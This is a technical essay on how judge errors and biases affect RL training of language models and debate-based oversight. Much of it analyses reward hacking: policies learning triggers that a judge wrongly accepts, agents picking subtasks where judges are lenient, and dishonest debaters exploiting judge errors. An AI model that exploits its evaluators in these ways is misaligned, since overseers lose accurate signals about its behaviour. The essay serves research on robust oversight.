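To turn advantages into changes in the policy, write $b = 1/(1+e^{-z})$, where training adjusts the number $z$ and a higher $z$ means more incorrect outputs. Reinforcing an incorrect output raises $z$ in proportion to $1-b$, and reinforcing a correct one lowers it in proportion to $b$. Weighting each effect by how often that kind of output occurs and by its average advantage gives the expected change per step, where $\eta$ is the learning rate:

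$$\Delta z = \eta\big[\,b(1-b)A_{\text{incorrect}} - (1-b)\,b\,A_{\text{correct}}\big] = -\eta\,\frac{J}{\sigma}\,b(1-b)$$

A small change in $z$ changes $b$ by $b(1-b)$ times as much, so

$$\frac{db}{d\tau} = -\eta\,\frac{J}{\sigma}\,b^2(1-b)^2$$

where $\tau$ counts training steps. Every factor on the right except J is positive whenever the policy is sometimes right and sometimes wrong, so J alone sets the direction. If J is above 0, incorrect outputs decline towards zero. If J is 0, their expected share does not change. If J is below 0, they grow until the policy is always wrong. In the full version, which allows for several correct and several incorrect ways of answering, the right-hand side gains another positive factor and the direction is the same. Rad and colleagues also tested the prediction by training a small model on programming problems with deliberately falsified rewards.

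### The assumptions behind the result

The derivation uses one value of $t$ for all correct outputs to a question and one value of $f$ for all incorrect ones, which is what it means for errors to be random within a question. If the judge accepts one kind of wrong answer more often than another, the two kinds no longer have the same advantage, and J for the whole question doesn't capture that difference.

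The equation describes a single question, so J must be measured on that question. A judge with an overall J of 0.64 may have a J of −0.2 on hard questions, as in the earlier example, and the theory then predicts that the policy will get worse at them. In practice, training on easy questions also affects how a model answers hard ones, which the equation leaves out. If the rates change during training, the equation still gives the direction in which the policy is moving at each moment.

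The policy must also produce some correct outputs at the start. At $b = 1$ nothing changes, because there are no correct outputs to reward. The mathematics also assumes small steps, new outputs from the current policy at every update, and groups large enough for averages to be exact. Real groups are small, so the policy moves randomly around the predicted path, with fluctuations inversely proportional to the square root of the group size. At $J = 0$ only these fluctuations remain. When $J$ is small and positive, the signal is weak, so it takes larger batches to distinguish it from the fluctuations.

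### Why noisy training ends lower in practice

With J above 0 and no limit on training, the equation predicts the same endpoint for a noisy judge as for a perfect one. Rad and colleagues estimate that training with a judge whose J is 0.5 takes about twice as many steps, in line with a slowdown of 1/J. The 1/J estimate is reasonable early in training but too low later. Suppose a policy starts out wrong half the time, and training with a perfect judge would reduce this to 5%. With a judge who flips 30% of verdicts (J = 0.4), the equation gives an error rate of 20% after the same number of steps. Reaching 5% takes about 3.6 times as many steps, rather than the 2.5 times given by 1/J.

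The extra delay comes from false negatives. Once nearly all outputs are correct, most rejections in a group are mistakes, and the rare incorrect output no longer stands out. Rad and colleagues show that errors eventually decline in proportion to $1/\tau$ if the judge rejects any correct outputs, and to $1/\tau^2$ if it never does.

The earlier point that false positives do the most harm on hard questions also follows from the equation. Compare a strict judge who accepts 30% of correct outputs and no incorrect ones with a lenient judge who accepts all correct outputs and 70% of incorrect ones. Both have a J of 0.3. If the policy is wrong 90% of the time, it learns 2.6 times as fast under the strict judge. If it is wrong 10% of the time, the lenient judge has the same advantage. Small groups reduce the strict judge's advantage on hard questions. With eight outputs per question, the strict judge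 would accept no outputs in 78% of groups, and the policy would learn nothing from those groups, which cuts the advantage to about 1.3 times.

A KL penalty lowers the endpoint even with unlimited training. The simplest case is training on the raw verdicts, without group normalization. With random errors, an output's average reward is $f + J R^*$, where $R^*$ is the true reward. The constant $f$ does not affect which policy is best, so maximising the average verdict minus $\beta$ times the divergence gives the same policy as maximising

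$$\text{average true reward} - \frac{\beta}{J}\cdot D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_0)$$

A judge with a J of 0.4 therefore has the same effect as a perfect judge with a penalty 2.5 times as strong. The best policy under the penalty multiplies the starting odds of a wrong answer by $e^{-J/\beta}$. With $\beta = 0.25$ and a policy that starts out wrong half the time, a perfect judge leads to 1.8% wrong answers, and the noisy judge leads to 17%.

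Rad and colleagues find a similar balance point with group normalization. If J is positive, the policy's error rate settles between its starting value and zero. If J is negative, the error rate settles above its starting value, but the penalty keeps it below 100%. A developer who knows J could weaken the penalty to compensate for the noise, but this would also let the policy move further from the outputs used to measure J.

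### Two judges with the same accuracy

Whether a judge's errors average out depends on more than its accuracy. Suppose a steady judge is right with probability 0.7 on every question, while a patchy judge is right with probability 0.85 on 80% of questions and 0.10 on the other 20%. Both are 70% accurate, since 0.8 × 0.85 + 0.2 × 0.10 = 0.70. Suppose also that each judge votes several times on the same question, with independent errors, and the majority verdict stands.

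| Votes per question | Steady judge | Patchy judge |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 70% | 70% |
| 3 | 78% | 76% |
| 9 | 90% | 80% |
| Unlimited | 100% | 80% |

More votes help the steady judge on every question, but they help the patchy judge only on the 80% of questions where it is usually right. On the other 20%, voting cuts the chance of a correct verdict from 10% to almost zero, because most of the votes are wrong.

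The same thing happens in training. If each judge is equally accurate on correct and incorrect answers, the steady judge has a J of 0.4 on every question. The patchy judge has a J of 0.7 on 80% of questions and −0.8 on the other 20%, which also averages 0.4. The equation predicts that a policy trained with the steady judge will improve slowly on every question. It predicts that a policy trained with the patchy judge will improve faster on the 80% and get worse on the 20%, and that the gap between the two groups will widen as training continues.

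A developer can tell the two judges apart by asking each question twice. The steady judge would give the same answer both times on 58% of questions, and the patchy judge on 76%. When two judges are equally accurate, the one that agrees with itself more often repeats more of its errors. Real model judges seem closer to the patchy judge, because repeated voting removed only 19% of GPT-4-Turbo's errors in the reading-comprehension debates of Khan and colleagues.

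### Correcting for known error rates

A developer who knows how often a judge errs can account for this in training, for example by building the error rate into the reward model's predictions, as Christiano and colleagues did. They assumed a 10% chance of a random answer, which is the flip formula with $h = 0.05$, since half of all random answers are right by chance. The reward model then doesn't have to shrink its underlying scores to fit the wrong verdicts.

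Natarajan and colleagues instead change the loss, the quantity that measures how badly a prediction fits a label and that training tries to reduce. If 30% of labels are flipped, they replace the loss on each observed label with

$$1.75 \times \text{loss on the observed label} - 0.75 \times \text{loss on the opposite label}$$

The weights come from dividing 0.7 and 0.3 by $1-2h = 0.4$. The loss on the wrong label cancels exactly when averaged over the flips, leaving only the loss on the true label. If the error rates are unequal, the weights differ between the two labels, but the method is the same. The method removes the distortion in the scores but doesn't recover lost information. The larger weights magnify chance variation in the data, so more labels are still needed.

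*Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable yet Noisy Rewards under Imperfect Verifiers* (Cai, Wang and colleagues, 2025) applies similar ideas to the policy's reward. Its "backward" correction scores each verdict as 1 or 0, subtracts the false positive rate, and divides by J. For the judge that accepts 85% of correct outputs and 30% of incorrect ones, an acceptance becomes a reward of 1.27 and a rejection becomes −0.55. Correct outputs then earn 1 on average and incorrect ones 0, as they would with a perfect judge. When J is close to zero, dividing by it makes the rewards very large and training unstable.

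The "forward" correction avoids the division and needs only the false negative rate. For the same judge, it gives an accepted output a weight of 0.15 and a rejected one −0.85. These weights average to zero for correct outputs and −0.55 for incorrect ones, so the policy learns by making incorrect outputs less likely. Cai and colleagues estimate the false negative rate during training by sending a random sample of rejected answers to a second verifier. A debate version could send rejected answers to a stronger judge, but that judge's own errors would limit the accuracy of the estimate.

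Random errors already leave the average direction of an update on raw verdicts correct, so neither correction changes it. The forward weights are the verdict minus a constant. Both corrections change the size and variability of the updates, and the backward version also restores the balance between the reward and the KL penalty. Under group normalization, a backward correction applied to the rewards has no effect, because subtracting the average and dividing by the standard deviation cancels it. Cai and colleagues therefore insert their corrected values after the point where normalization would occur. They report better results than with uncorrected training, probably because of these changes in size and variability.

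All of these methods assume that the error rates depend only on whether the output is correct. Cai and colleagues acknowledge that this assumption often fails, and cite false positive rates of 35% to 66.8% for model verifiers when an answer opens with a stock phrase about solving the problem step by step. Suppose the judge accepts 30% of incorrect answers overall but 60% of those with such an opening. After the backward correction, incorrect answers earn an average of 0 overall, but those with the opening still earn an average of 0.55, so the policy is still rewarded for using the phrase.

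A judge's verdicts alone are not enough to estimate a separate error rate for each output. If a judge accepts an answer in 60% of repeated debates, the answer may be correct and wrongly rejected 40% of the time, or incorrect and wrongly accepted 60% of the time. *CleanRM* (Pan, Yang and colleagues, 2026) uses a small set of clean labels to train a model that predicts error rates from the content of each output, then uses those rates to correct the loss. The paper proves that the corrected loss is right on average if the predicted rates are accurate and J is positive for every output. However, developers don't have clean labels for questions that are too hard for anyone to check.

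## Why optimization amplifies systematic errors

Systematic errors favour a particular way of answering, so they don't average out as random errors do. Training amplifies them in two stages. First, a reward model fitted to the verdicts learns the judge's bias along with the judge's other preferences. The policy then shifts towards outputs that the bias favours, so an error that was rare in the first debates can become common. When the verdicts serve directly as the policy's reward, only the second stage applies.

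### More verdicts, same bias

The judge in the earlier example picks the longer of two equally correct answers 60% of the time, so the best-fitting reward model scores the longer answer 0.41 higher. With 100 such verdicts, the estimate of that gap has a standard error of about 0.20, so chance could hide much of the bias, but with 10,000 the standard error falls to 0.02. More verdicts from the same judge reduce the chance variation and leave the bias, which the reward model then reproduces almost exactly. Testing the reward model on held-out verdicts from the same judge won't expose the problem, because a model that has learned the bias predicts those verdicts better than one that hasn't.

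With more data, a reward model can also learn the judge's rare biases. Suppose 1% of outputs contain a bad argument that the judge always accepts, while the judge accepts 10% of other wrong outputs. A set of 500 verdicts would include about five examples of the argument, and a reward model might treat them as ordinary wrong answers that the judge happened to accept. It would then not pass the judge's weakness on to the policy. A set of 100,000 verdicts would include about 1,000 examples, all accepted, and the reward model would probably learn that the judge accepts the argument.

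### A trigger in 1% of outputs

To see the second stage, assume that training reaches the best policy under a KL penalty of strength $\beta$. That policy has a simple form:

$$\pi^*(y) = \frac{\pi_0(y)\, e^{r(y)/\beta}}{Z}$$

Each output's new probability is its starting probability $\pi_0(y)$ multiplied by a factor that grows with its reward, then rescaled by $Z$ so that the probabilities add up to 1. A smaller $\beta$ means a weaker penalty and more optimization.

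Suppose 60% of the starting policy's outputs are correct, and the judge accepts 90% of them. Another 39% are plainly wrong, and the judge accepts 10% of those. The last 1% are wrong in a way that the judge always accepts. The judge therefore classifies 0.9 × 60% + 0.9 × 39% ≈ 89% of outputs correctly. The reward is the judge's acceptance rate.

Only differences in reward matter, so the correct outputs can serve as the baseline. Plainly wrong outputs receive 0.8 less, and outputs with the trigger receive 0.1 more. Optimizing at $\beta = 0.05$ multiplies the weight of the plainly wrong outputs by $e^{-16}$, which nearly eliminates them. It multiplies the weight of the trigger outputs by $e^{2}$, or about 7.4, raising it from 0.01 to 0.074. Correct outputs keep their weight of 0.60 and make up 0.60/0.674 of the total, or 89%.

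The table repeats this calculation for other penalties. Its last column describes a second judge with the same overall false positive rate, 12.25%, spread evenly over all wrong outputs.

| $\beta$ | Correct | Plainly wrong | Trigger | Average verdict | Correct, if errors are even |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 60% | 39% | 1% | 0.59 | 60% |
| 1 | 76% | 22% | 1.4% | 0.72 | 77% |
| 0.2 | 96% | 1.1% | 2.6% | 0.89 | 98.7% |
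| 0.1 | 96% | 0.02% | 4.3% | 0.90 | 99.97% |
| 0.05 | 89% | almost 0 | 11% | 0.91 | almost 100% |
| 0.02 | 29% | almost 0 | 71% | 0.97 | almost 100% |
| 0.01 | 0.3% | almost 0 | 99.7% | 1.00 | almost 100% |

At first, optimization mostly removes plainly wrong outputs, because that is where the reward gap is largest. Accuracy peaks at 96.6% when $\beta$ is about 0.16. By then few plainly wrong outputs remain, and the only way left to raise the average verdict is to replace correct outputs with the trigger. The average verdict keeps rising throughout, so a developer who watched only that number would see no warning. (Experiments with real reward models show a similar rise and fall in the true reward.)

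The two judges have the same accuracy and the same J of 0.78 on the starting outputs, so neither number can be used to predict which judge's policy will end up almost always right and which almost always wrong. The first judge's accuracy on its policy's outputs falls from 89% to 0.2%, even though its standards never change in this example.

Best-of-n selection produces the same effect. If a reward model has learned the acceptance rates exactly, it ranks the trigger above every correct output, so best-of-n selects a trigger whenever the n samples include one. Accuracy rises from 60% to 94% at n = 5, then falls to 37% at n = 100.

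### What decides whether the trigger takes over

The starting odds of a trigger output against a correct one are 1 to 60, and optimization multiplies them by $e^{g/\beta}$, where $g$ is the trigger's lead in reward and $\beta$ is the strength of the penalty. The two become equally common when $\beta = g/\ln 60$, which is about 0.024 for a lead of 0.1, and the trigger becomes more common under any weaker penalty. Rarity offers only modest protection because this threshold depends on the logarithm of the starting odds. If the trigger appeared in one output in a million instead of one in a hundred, it would be 10,000 times rarer, but the threshold would fall only to 0.0075, about a third of its previous value.

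The size of the trigger's lead over correct outputs matters more. The trigger leads here only because the judge rejects 10% of correct outputs. If the judge accepted them all, the trigger could not gain on them, and accuracy would approach 98.4%. Random false negatives only slow training when they are the judge's sole problem, but here they let outputs that exploit the false positive gain on correct ones.

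For the same reason, a critic doesn't have to expose the trigger every time. If it succeeds in half of the debates, the judge accepts the trigger 50% of the time, compared with 90% for correct answers. Optimization then removes the trigger along with the other wrong answers. This benefit disappears if the critic also persuades the judge to reject correct answers just as often.

Training on a reward model's raw scores can widen the trigger's lead over correct outputs. A model fitted to accept-or-reject verdicts produces log-odds, so correct outputs, which the judge accepts 90% of the time, score 2.2, and plainly wrong ones, accepted 10% of the time, score −2.2. If the judge accepts the trigger 99.9% of the time and the model fits that rate accurately, the trigger scores 6.9. It then leads correct outputs by 4.7, more than the 4.4 between correct and plainly wrong outputs. In acceptance rates,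 the first gap is only an eighth of the second. With raw scores, no choice of $\beta$ brings accuracy above about 82%. Converting the scores back into probabilities before training avoids this particular loss of accuracy.

The example is harsher than some real cases, partly because it treats all correct outputs alike. Some correct outputs may be so clear that the judge always accepts them. If these made up 10% of the starting outputs, the policy would converge on a mixture of them and the trigger, and 91% of its answers would be correct.

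The formula also describes the best policy under the penalty, but training may never reach that policy. If a trigger appears in 1% of outputs, 92% of groups of eight outputs would contain no trigger for the reward to reinforce. Updates also change related outputs together. Egashira and colleagues found that relatively rare trigger phrases tended to disappear during training if they usually accompanied wrong answers, presumably because the policy unlearned the phrases along with the errors. It is hard to predict how often this would keep a policy from learning to exploit a judge's weakness. According to Gupta and Joshi, random errors can be analyzed through J, but no comparable analysis exists yet for exploitable errors under group-relative training.

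### Which systematic errors training amplifies

The same formula shows why some systematic errors do little lasting harm. Suppose half of the correct outputs include a hedge such as "probably", and the judge always rejects these. It accepts 90% of the other correct outputs and 10% of wrong ones. At $\beta = 1$, the policy is right 70% of the time, compared with 77% if the judge ignored hedging. At $\beta = 0.2$, it is right 98% of the time, because it has moved to correct answers without hedges. The policy avoids a systematic false negative as long as it can find another correct way to answer, though here it loses the hedges, including any that were appropriate. If the judge rejects everything in some subject, the policy has no accepted answers to move to and learns nothing there.

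A bias has no effect on the policy if it changes the reward of every output for a question by the same amount. For example, a judge who is more lenient in chemistry than in history adds the same amount to the reward of every chemistry answer, right or wrong. The formula compares only outputs for the same question, so the extra reward cancels. Group normalization also removes it.

Leniency that changes the ranking of answers does not cancel out. On questions where J is −0.2, a policy that starts out wrong half the time would end up wrong 88% of the time at $\beta = 0.1$. A policy normally cannot choose its questions, but an agent that picks its own subtasks may be able to exploit this bias by seeking out subjects where the judge is lenient.

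The effect of an exploitable false positive on accuracy depends largely on whether its trigger can accompany a correct answer. Suppose the judge always accepts outputs that begin with a certain phrase, as 1% of both correct and incorrect outputs do. At $\beta = 0.1$, the policy is right 98% of the time. At $\beta = 0.01$, nearly every output has the phrase, the verdict no longer depends on the answer, and accuracy falls back to 60%. If the phrase occurred only with wrong answers, accuracy would fall close to zero. Experiments with injected triggers produce both outcomes, a plateau and a collapse.

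### Accurate reward models that train bad policies

A reward model with a low average error can still be very wrong about some outputs. If it is right about 99% of outputs and wrong by a full point about the other 1%, its average error is 0.01, but a policy that learns to produce outputs from that 1% can lose all of the true reward. The average error limits this loss only if it is small compared with the probability of the rarest output the policy could learn to produce. There are too many possible long texts for this condition to hold.

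A strong KL penalty limits this amplification. When rewards lie between 0 and 1, the best policy under a penalty with coefficient $\beta$ can increase the probability of any set of outputs by a factor of at most $e^{1/\beta}$. At $\beta = 0.2$, this factor is 148, so a weakness that starts out in one output per million stays below 0.015% of outputs. At $\beta = 0.05$, the factor is nearly 500 million, which is too large to keep such a weakness rare.

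This happened in simulated robot tasks when Tien, He and colleagues trained reward models on 52,326 comparisons of robot behaviour, then trained a policy on each model's scores (*Causal Confusion and Reward Misidentification in Preference-Based Reward Learning*, 2022).

| Task | Reward model's accuracy on new comparisons | Success rate, learned reward | Success rate, true reward |
|---|---|---|---|
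| Reaching a target | 96.6% | 10% | 83% |
| Feeding a person | 97.6% | 60% | 99% |
| Scratching an itch | 92.8% | 1% | 97% |

The reward models gave the failing policies higher scores than the successful ones, so the training algorithm was not at fault. In the feeding task, nearly all the example movements approached the mouth from the front. The reward model learned to reward a smaller signed distance between spoon and mouth instead of a smaller absolute distance. The two distances are the same until the spoon reaches the mouth, but after that the signed version keeps rewarding movement behind the person's head.

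Tien and colleagues generated the comparisons in these runs from the true reward, so the failures came from gaps in the data rather than incorrect comparisons. A biased judge would add its own errors to those gaps. When they added noise to the comparisons, the policies became much worse while test accuracy stayed high. Random errors may do more harm than the averaging argument suggests when the policy can leave the region where the data lie. In a preliminary test, a penalty for leaving that region made performance even worse, because the policy exploited the learned component that estimated the penalty. A language model is in a safer position than these robots if it starts from the outputs the judge has seen and is trained with a KL penalty computed directly from its own probabilities.

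### How few wrong rewards are enough

In the 1% example, someone who knew about the trigger could discount it, but a learner that has only the rewards may be unable to. *Reinforcement Learning with a Corrupted Reward Channel* (Everitt, Krakovna and colleagues, 2017) studies an agent that moves between states, each with a true reward and an observed reward that may differ from it. Each state always gives the same observed reward, so the errors are systematic. For a policy trained on verdicts, each kind of output corresponds to a state.

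The first result allows any pattern of errors. For every world in which the observed rewards are right, there is another with the same observations in which the true rewards are exactly reversed. A policy that does well in one does badly in the other, and its observations cannot show which world it is in. Its worst-case regret, meaning the true reward it loses compared with a policy that knows the true rewards, is therefore at least half the largest worst-case regret any policy could have. In debate, this means that a judge's verdicts alone cannot show whether the judge is always right or always wrong.

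Failure is unsurprising if any reward error is possible, so Everitt and colleagues assumed that the observed reward is wrong in only a few states, that the agent can reach every state and stay there, and that many states have high true rewards. Two states with wrong rewards are still enough to make the agent fail almost completely. After exploring, the agent settles on the state that looks best. But its observations also fit a world where that state is almost worthless and a state that looks worthless is the best. In that world, with 100 states whose rewards could be wrong, the agent loses 0.99 of a possible reward of 1 at every step. An agent that treats observed rewards only as evidence about the true ones does equally badly, because it has no evidence about which observed rewards are wrong.

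These are worst cases. The theorem shows that such an arrangement of errors exists, but not how often a real judge would produce it. It also assumes the agent has unlimited time and no KL penalty, so it can abandon its starting behaviour completely.

Everitt and colleagues argue that the problem arises because an agent learns a state's reward only by being in that state, so it has no evidence against a reward that is too high. An agent that can also learn about a state from elsewhere can find the true reward if one of its sources is known to be reliable, or if more than twice as many sources report on each state as could be wrong, so three sources are needed if one could be wrong. Judging an output in several debates meets this condition only if the errors differ between debates, so a panel whose judges share their errors, as Kohli's did, would not meet it. Everitt and colleagues caution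 that a supervisor's misjudgments probably require different assumptions from the sensor faults they had in mind.

They also suggest making the agent less selective, which may help when high-reward states greatly outnumber the wrong ones. In the 1% example, choosing at random from the best-scoring 61% of outputs instead of always taking the top one would make 98.4% of answers correct.

### When a reward is safe to optimize

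*Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking* (Skalse, Howe and colleagues, 2022) defines a condition that would rule out such failures. A substitute reward is unhackable if no change of policy can raise it while lowering the true reward. The judge in the 1% example does not meet this condition, because moving one percentage point of probability from correct outputs to the trigger raises the average verdict by 0.001 and lowers accuracy by one percentage point.

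Their main theorem is that if the policy can adjust its probabilities freely, even within a small range, an unhackable reward must either rank all policies exactly as the true reward does or give them all the same value. A policy's average reward is a weighted sum over what it does, and if two such sums rank policies differently anywhere, some small shift of probability raises one and lowers the other. The problem remains even among policies that already score close to the maximum or are nearly deterministic.

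Random judge errors preserve the ranking of policies as long as J is positive and the error rates are the same for every question. A systematic error that makes the judge favour some outputs over others of equal quality does not preserve the ranking, even if the error is small.

The theorem does not cover a policy that must choose from a fixed list. Skalse and colleagues give the example of a robot that either cleans or skips each of three equally important rooms. Rewarding it for only two of the rooms is safe, because a choice that scores higher on those two never cleans fewer rooms in total. Rewarding it only for the attic is unsafe, because cleaning the attic alone then scores higher than cleaning the other two rooms. Language models assign adjustable probabilities to their outputs, so the theorem covers them.

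A reward can be hackable even if training never finds the hack or the hack is minor. Skalse and colleagues concede that their definition is arguably too strict, partly because it counts behaviour that training would be very unlikely to discover. *Correlated Proxies* (2024) calls it "clearly too restrictive". Its alternative definition, which *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (2025) restates, applies only to a substitute reward that correlates with the true reward under the starting policy. Such a substitute is hackable if maximising it leaves the true reward lower than it was under that policy.

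The judge in the 1% example would fail the looser test. Its acceptance rate has a correlation of 0.97 with correctness on the starting outputs, yet the policy that maximises acceptance is never right. With a KL penalty, the policy becomes worse than its starting point once $\beta$ falls below about 0.027. At $\beta = 0.05$ it would still count as an improvement, though it is already more than 7 points below its peak.

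### Whether a KL penalty limits the damage

The penalty works in the 1% example because reaching the trigger requires a large shift in probability for a small gain in reward. *Catastrophic Goodhart* (Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) showed that this protection can fail when some errors are enormous. The paper treats the measured reward as the true reward plus an error. The error is heavy-tailed if the probability of larger errors falls more slowly than any exponential, and light-tailed otherwise.

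Suppose the chance of an error larger than $t$ is $1/t^2$, which is heavy-tailed. If a policy raises the frequency of errors above 1,000 from one output per million to one per thousand, its average reward rises by at least 1, with a divergence of only about 0.006. Producing errors above a million in one output per million adds at least as much reward, with a divergence of about 0.00001. The policy can therefore gain any amount of measured reward with almost no divergence, while hardly changing its usual behaviour or its true performance. If the chance of an error above $t$ were $e^{-t}$, which is light-tailed, the same gain would require a divergence of about 1 in both cases.

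Kwa and colleagues prove that such policies exist when the error is heavy-tailed, but training may not find them. They also prove that if the error is light-tailed and independent of the true reward, and the true reward has no upper bound, then the best policy's true reward grows without limit as the penalty weakens.

They also tested two open reward models. One of them, Starling 7B-alpha, gave scores that looked light-tailed on text from a chat model. A search for high-scoring nonsense found nothing worth exploiting, since using the best example in 1% of outputs would have required a divergence of 13.35 for a gain of less than 0.03. The scores on random text were ambiguous, and light-tailed scores suggest but do not prove that the errors are light-tailed.

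Verdicts between 0 and 1 cannot be heavy-tailed, so the catastrophic case does not arise when the reward is an acceptance rate or vote share. It can still arise with a reward model's raw scores, which have no fixed limit. The reassuring result does not apply to verdicts, because correctness has an upper bound and, as Kwa and colleagues acknowledge, independence seems to fail in practice. In the 1% example, no error exceeds one point, but accuracy still falls to zero as the penalty weakens because the largest error occurs only in wrong answers.

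## What debate theory guarantees when the judge errs

Formal work on debate examines whether a human who can answer small questions can use debate to settle questions too large for them to examine. In these models, the debaters break a large question into small ones, the rules determine which small question the human answers, and that answer settles the debate. Most of the theorems define truth by the human's answers, so they guarantee that debate reproduces what the human would conclude after answering every small question, whether or not that conclusion is correct.

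*Collaborative Disagreement Resolution for Scalable Oversight* (2026) includes the judge's accuracy as an explicit quantity. In its model, a debate always ends with two opposing answers, so if the judge chooses between them at close to chance, the debate's result is also close to chance. The model assumes that a weak judge stays weak after hearing both sides, and the experiments on judges try to measure whether that is true.

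### Noisy answers

*Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate* models the human as a stochastic oracle. The judging procedure can question the oracle but not inspect it, and the oracle's answer to the same question can vary, as it would if each question went to a randomly chosen person. In the paper's example, a researcher wants to know whether caffeine helps students learn, and the plan is to review the existing studies, leaving out any with a clear methodological flaw. The human decides whether a particular study has such a flaw.

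The first debater carries out the plan step by step and states how likely people are to give each answer. It might claim that three quarters of people would find a flaw in one study. The opponent can stop the debate there and dispute the figure. Human raters then answer that single question many times, and the first debater wins if the share who find a flaw is close enough to three quarters.

Under the theorem, an honest debater wins at least 60% of the time, even against an opponent with unlimited computing power, and repeating the debate raises this figure. The number of human answers needed grows with the square of $K$ and does not depend on the length of the plan. $K$ measures the plan's sensitivity. If no answer's probability changes by more than $\delta$, the probability of the final result changes by less than $K\delta$. With the published constants, one dispute would take about 20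 million answers even at $K = 1$, so the theorem describes how the number of answers grows but does not give a practical estimate of how many are needed.

Asking more people gives a better estimate of what people say, even when most of them are wrong. Suppose a study is sound, but 75% of people mistake its unusual design for a flaw. A debater who estimates that 75% will object beats one who says 5%, the share who would object if they understood the design. Training therefore teaches the policy to predict the mistake, however many people are asked.

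Low sensitivity protects against small biases. If the plan would give the right result with probability 2/3 under unbiased answers, it still does so more than half the time when $K\delta$ is at most 1/6. At $K = 5$, this allows a bias of about 3 percentage points on every question, far less than the bias on a question that most people get wrong. The paper describes both people and reward models fitted to a limited sample of their judgments as fallible, but leaves open whether debate could still work if the oracle got some limited set of questions wrong.

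### Letting the critic overwrite answers

Argument alone may not correct a judge's false beliefs. In *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (2026), model judges primed with false beliefs lost 1.7 to 12.6 points of accuracy during multi-judge debates, while those with well-founded beliefs gained 4.0 to 7.9.

In May 2025 Irving, then at the UK AI Security Institute, proposed a rule for handling judge errors. He assumed that the human is wrong on at most a fraction $\varepsilon$ of questions, but that we don't know which ones. The agents that Everitt and colleagues studied failed under a similar assumption because they had no evidence about which rewards were wrong, but the critic in a debate might have evidence about where the human is wrong.

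Irving's rule lets the critic, Bob, replace the human's answers with any answers he likes on up to a fraction $\varepsilon$ of questions, which he chooses. If the proposer, Alice, defends a false claim, an honest Bob can correct exactly the answers the human gets wrong, and the debate then runs as if the human made no errors. But a dishonest Bob has the same power against a true claim, so Alice needs an argument that survives any replacements he makes. Irving concludes that, with debaters of unlimited ability, Alice can win if and only if such an argument exists.

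Suppose there are 1,000 equally common questions and $\varepsilon$ is 0.5%, so Bob can overwrite five answers. A proof with ten steps fails if he overwrites any one of them. An argument that needs a majority of 15 observations survives, because ten still support it. With 21 observations, it would survive even if the human also got five others wrong. The rule removes false positives but introduces false negatives, especially for arguments in which every step matters.

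Bob can't list his choice for every possible question, so Irving suggests saving a copy of Bob at the start and asking it, afresh each time, whether to overwrite a given answer. Sampling questions and counting how often the copy says yes would enforce the limit. But the copy would need to have worked out a great deal in advance, which Irving thinks could be very hard. If the debaters have limited computing power, the rule covers only sets of errors that they can describe efficiently.

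### Which questions the fraction refers to

The main difficulty is that $\varepsilon$ depends on which questions people count and how often each comes up. Irving distinguishes the questions people normally receive from those that trained debaters bring to them. The two can differ enormously, because debaters may learn to steer towards strange questions that make up a tiny share of the normal ones.

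Suppose people answer 1% of normal questions incorrectly, and training has taught the debaters to end half of all debates on the questions people get wrong, so people give the wrong answer in half of the debates. If Bob is allowed to change 1% of the answers to the questions that debates end on, he can correct only a small part of these errors. If he is instead allowed to change 1% of the answers to normal questions, he can correct them all, but a dishonest Bob can also change the answers that decide half the debates, and few true claims would then survive debate.

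Developers can observe the debate questions by running the trained debaters, but they may not know the distribution of normal questions. Whether the limit on human error applies to debate questions or normal ones, it remains an assumption. Irving points out that a low error rate on normal questions does not make a debate safe. Measuring the error rate on debate questions helps only until further training changes what the debaters ask.

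### Whether anyone could know the fraction

Wei Dai, a computer engineer who writes about AI alignment, asked how an experiment could verify $\varepsilon$ when many of the questions have no known answers. Irving offered two replies. Sometimes a team of experts with more time can produce more accurate answers, and if developers know the distribution of questions, they can use those answers to estimate the error rate. Otherwise they could raise $\varepsilon$ until the system stops making progress on some useful task, such as AI safety research, and then lower it a little. Irving conceded that the second option "isn't amazing". It finds the highest rate of human error at which the system's arguments can still be useful, but provides no evidence that people err less often than that.

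Dai also doubted that useful arguments would survive. He imagined a debate about one particular computer program, with the human replaced by an oracle that knows whether any given program eventually stops. Only a tiny fraction of the oracle's answers bear on this program, so Bob can overwrite every relevant one. Alice then struggles unless she can prove her claim without the oracle.

The same could happen with human judges, since the facts relevant to any one question are a small part of what people might be asked about. As Dai noted, the attack depends on Bob choosing his set after he sees the question. Making him choose beforehand would seem to weaken the attack, because an honest Bob's list of human errors needn't depend on the question. But an honest Bob would then have to list the errors on every subject in advance.

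In a related exchange, Dai worried that debate would push people, by accident or by design, onto unfamiliar questions that take slow philosophical reflection to answer well. Irving hoped for protocols that report uncertainty when the questions move too far from familiar ones. He also argued that an imperfect theory can remain useful, as Newtonian physics has. Dai objected that people can see that philosophical theories fail on some questions but can't say exactly where they hold. Irving answered that people at least know the range of energies and sizes over which they have tested Newtonian physics. Debaters could argue that a question falls outside that range, even if nobody could judge arguments in the theory that replaces it. He accepted that this approach limits what the system can do and fails if success requires the better theory. Dai replied that decision theory, the study of rational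 choice, is in a far more confusing state than the comparison with physics suggests.

### Arguments that depend on many uncertain claims

Even with a perfect judge, debates that repeatedly break a claim into smaller ones are also vulnerable to what researchers call obfuscated arguments. Suppose Alice claims that a very large number is prime. She divides the possible factors into ranges and claims that no range contains one. If the number is the product of two large primes, both debaters can quickly establish that it isn't prime, but neither can find the factors. Bob therefore knows that one of Alice's claims about the ranges is false but can't tell which to challenge.

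*Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2025) removes the need for Bob to find the flaw. Instead, he estimates the probability that each of Alice's claims is true. Alice picks one claim for the next round and says whether his estimate is too high or too low. In the last round, his estimate is compared with the human's answer. She gains only if she got the direction right, and her gain is proportional to his error. If she can't find the flaw in her own argument either, she can't gain from his uncertainty.

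This works for honest provers only if their arguments are stable. An argument is $\rho$-stable if, whenever each supporting claim's answer changes with probability at most $\delta$, the conclusion changes with probability at most $\rho\delta$. Suppose Alice claims that most studies support a drug, and two thirds of them do. Then $\rho$ is about 4, however many studies there are. If her conclusion instead requires all of 99 claims to hold, $\rho$ is 99. A dishonest Bob could then divide a large error into small errors across the 99 estimates, and Alice would receive little reward for exposing any one of them.

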